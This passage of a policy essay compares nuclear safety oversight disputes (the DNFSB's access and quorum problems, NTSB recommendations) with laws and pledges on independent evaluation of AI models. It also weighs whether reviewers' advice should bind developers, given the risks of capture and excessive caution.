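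In a letter of 29 April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) answered that Congress had already rejected these positions in 2019. The board has the stronger argument about drafts. The amended law forbids it to publish deliberative information that it receives from the department, and such a ban would make little sense if the board was never supposed to receive any. The memorandum's argument is stronger on weapons, because the law does exclude the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. But the officials left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any information on weapons that it needs for the rest of its work.

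The dispute has already stopped one review, which concerned the electrical testers that workers at the Pantex Plant in Texas use when they assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into an explosive. The board's staff held two meetings about the testers, but on 11 March the department's weapons agency paused its help to consider whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. By July the board had been unable to carry out the review.

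In another case the board missed its chance to comment before a rule was issued. Its staff asked the department for a list, by 18 December 2025, of the regulations it was considering letting expire. They never received the list, and in May 2026 the department issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several regulations. Changing an issued rule is harder than changing a draft, because the board has to persuade the department to reverse a decision it has already made.

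Neugeboren (2026) reported in late November on the continuing dispute over the department's nuclear site in Nevada, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The board had told Congress that it lacked unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work there.

The board has also nearly run out of members. The law provides for five, but Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that a departure in October 2025 left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. Lee signed the July 2026 report alone. The 2019 legislation that strengthened the board's access contributed to the shortage, because it also stopped most members from staying on after their terms end (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

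The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January unless new members arrived, because it would by then have gone a year without the three members it needs for a quorum. It could then offer only non-binding advice. The secretary could always reject the board's recommendations, so the practical loss is the procedure in the table, which only a formal recommendation can start. Some department officials have also blamed the lack of a quorum for not answering other requests. The board replies that the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on how many members it has, and nothing in the 2019 wording on access suggests otherwise. But the department faces no immediate penalty for missing a deadline, and the board's remedy is to tell Congress.

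### Answering accident investigators

A simpler duty to answer applies to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Federal law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to him, stating whether he will adopt all, part or none of it and giving reasons for any refusal. The duty doesn't cover airlines and manufacturers, which also receive recommendations from the board. It also doesn't protect the people who write the recommendations. Hoff (2026), in *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, reports that a judge dismissed a lawsuit by a member whom President Trump had removed. The judge cited a Supreme Court decision in June that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without limit. A member who expects a recommendation to annoy the President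 now has more reason to soften it.

### What the AI rules require

Rules for AI companies have so far dealt mainly with whether outsiders review a model at all.

According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is stricter. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, with adequate access and time. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for evaluators and could not find any. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the company's own report on the model, and the public gets a summary at most. The company must explain its reasoning to the office, but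 it doesn't have to answer the evaluators publicly and may disagree with their conclusions.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publicly disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of the risks posed by models that developers use internally.

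Two other Californian bills concern the reviewers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. According to NPR, a nonprofit called Fathom has pushed for laws of this general kind. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a mandatory state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither version would require developers to hire a reviewer.

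Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A year may be too long between audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, people could still be relying on a January audit in November, after the company has replaced its main model twice.

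The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it, and NPR reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company that broke the promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's goodwill. It is hard to tell what the accord has added, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators before anyone signed.

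| Rule | Who it applies to | From when | Duty concerning outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement of the Act from August 2026 | Commission a review and admit the reviewers, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | January 2026 | None of the four; disclose any use of outsiders |
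| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Developers that seek certification | Once in force | None of the four; certification is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | AI auditors | 2027 | None of the four; auditors must enrol |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | 2028 | Commission a yearly audit |
| White House Accord | Six companies | September 2026 | None in law; a promise to commission a review |

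OpenAI voluntarily replied to its gpt-oss reviewers, which suggests that any of these could include a duty to publish reasons, like the energy secretary's, without much extra work.

### Whether the advice should bind

The case for also requiring companies to follow the advice is strongest when others bear most of the harm from the decision. In the earlier worked example, the executive bore only a fifth of the harm and launched despite the reviewer's warnings. The expected loss stayed at 4 per release, but it would have fallen to 2 if a law had required her to follow the warnings.

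That calculation assumes that a veto wouldn't change how the reviewer behaves, but it might. People would blame her for an accident after a launch she had allowed, but hardly anyone would notice a good product she had delayed. If she became so cautious that she stopped 95 of the 100 flawed releases and also 600 of the 900 sound ones, the delays would raise the loss to about 3.7, nearly what it was without any review.

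The reviewer can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming too lenient. A company has much more reason to win over a reviewer who can stop a launch than one it can ignore. If she comes to share the company's view and stops only 10 flawed releases and 10 sound ones, the loss is again about 3.7. The company can also tell the public that an independent expert approved everything it released.

Capture is a realistic worry in AI because the field is small. NPR puts it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people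 with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. A law that required only an "independent" review would need to specify whether such a firm qualifies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These protections would help against capture, but less against excessive caution, because an overseer will find it easier to punish an auditor for a disaster than for a needless delay.

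The energy department's officials reasonably insisted that whoever is responsible for operating a dangerous plant must be the one to decide. If an outside reviewer has the final say, managers may try to satisfy her instead of looking for faults she has missed. They may also tell her less, as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model does when his boss can overrule him. A veto inside the organisation, such as that of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, keeps responsibility in one place but gives up some independence.

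Reviewers have little power in a purely voluntary system, though. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that laws should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. These are reasons to legally require companies to commission outside reviewers and give them access, even if companies don't have to follow their advice.

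A law could also give the reviewer a narrower veto. She could hold a launch until she had received the model, the records and the working days she was entitled to, but the executive would still decide whether the product was safe enough. Others could check whether she had received her 20 days, so she would have less reason to be cautious and the company would have less to gain by winning her over. The company could still accuse her of stalling, and somebody would have to settle those disputes quickly.
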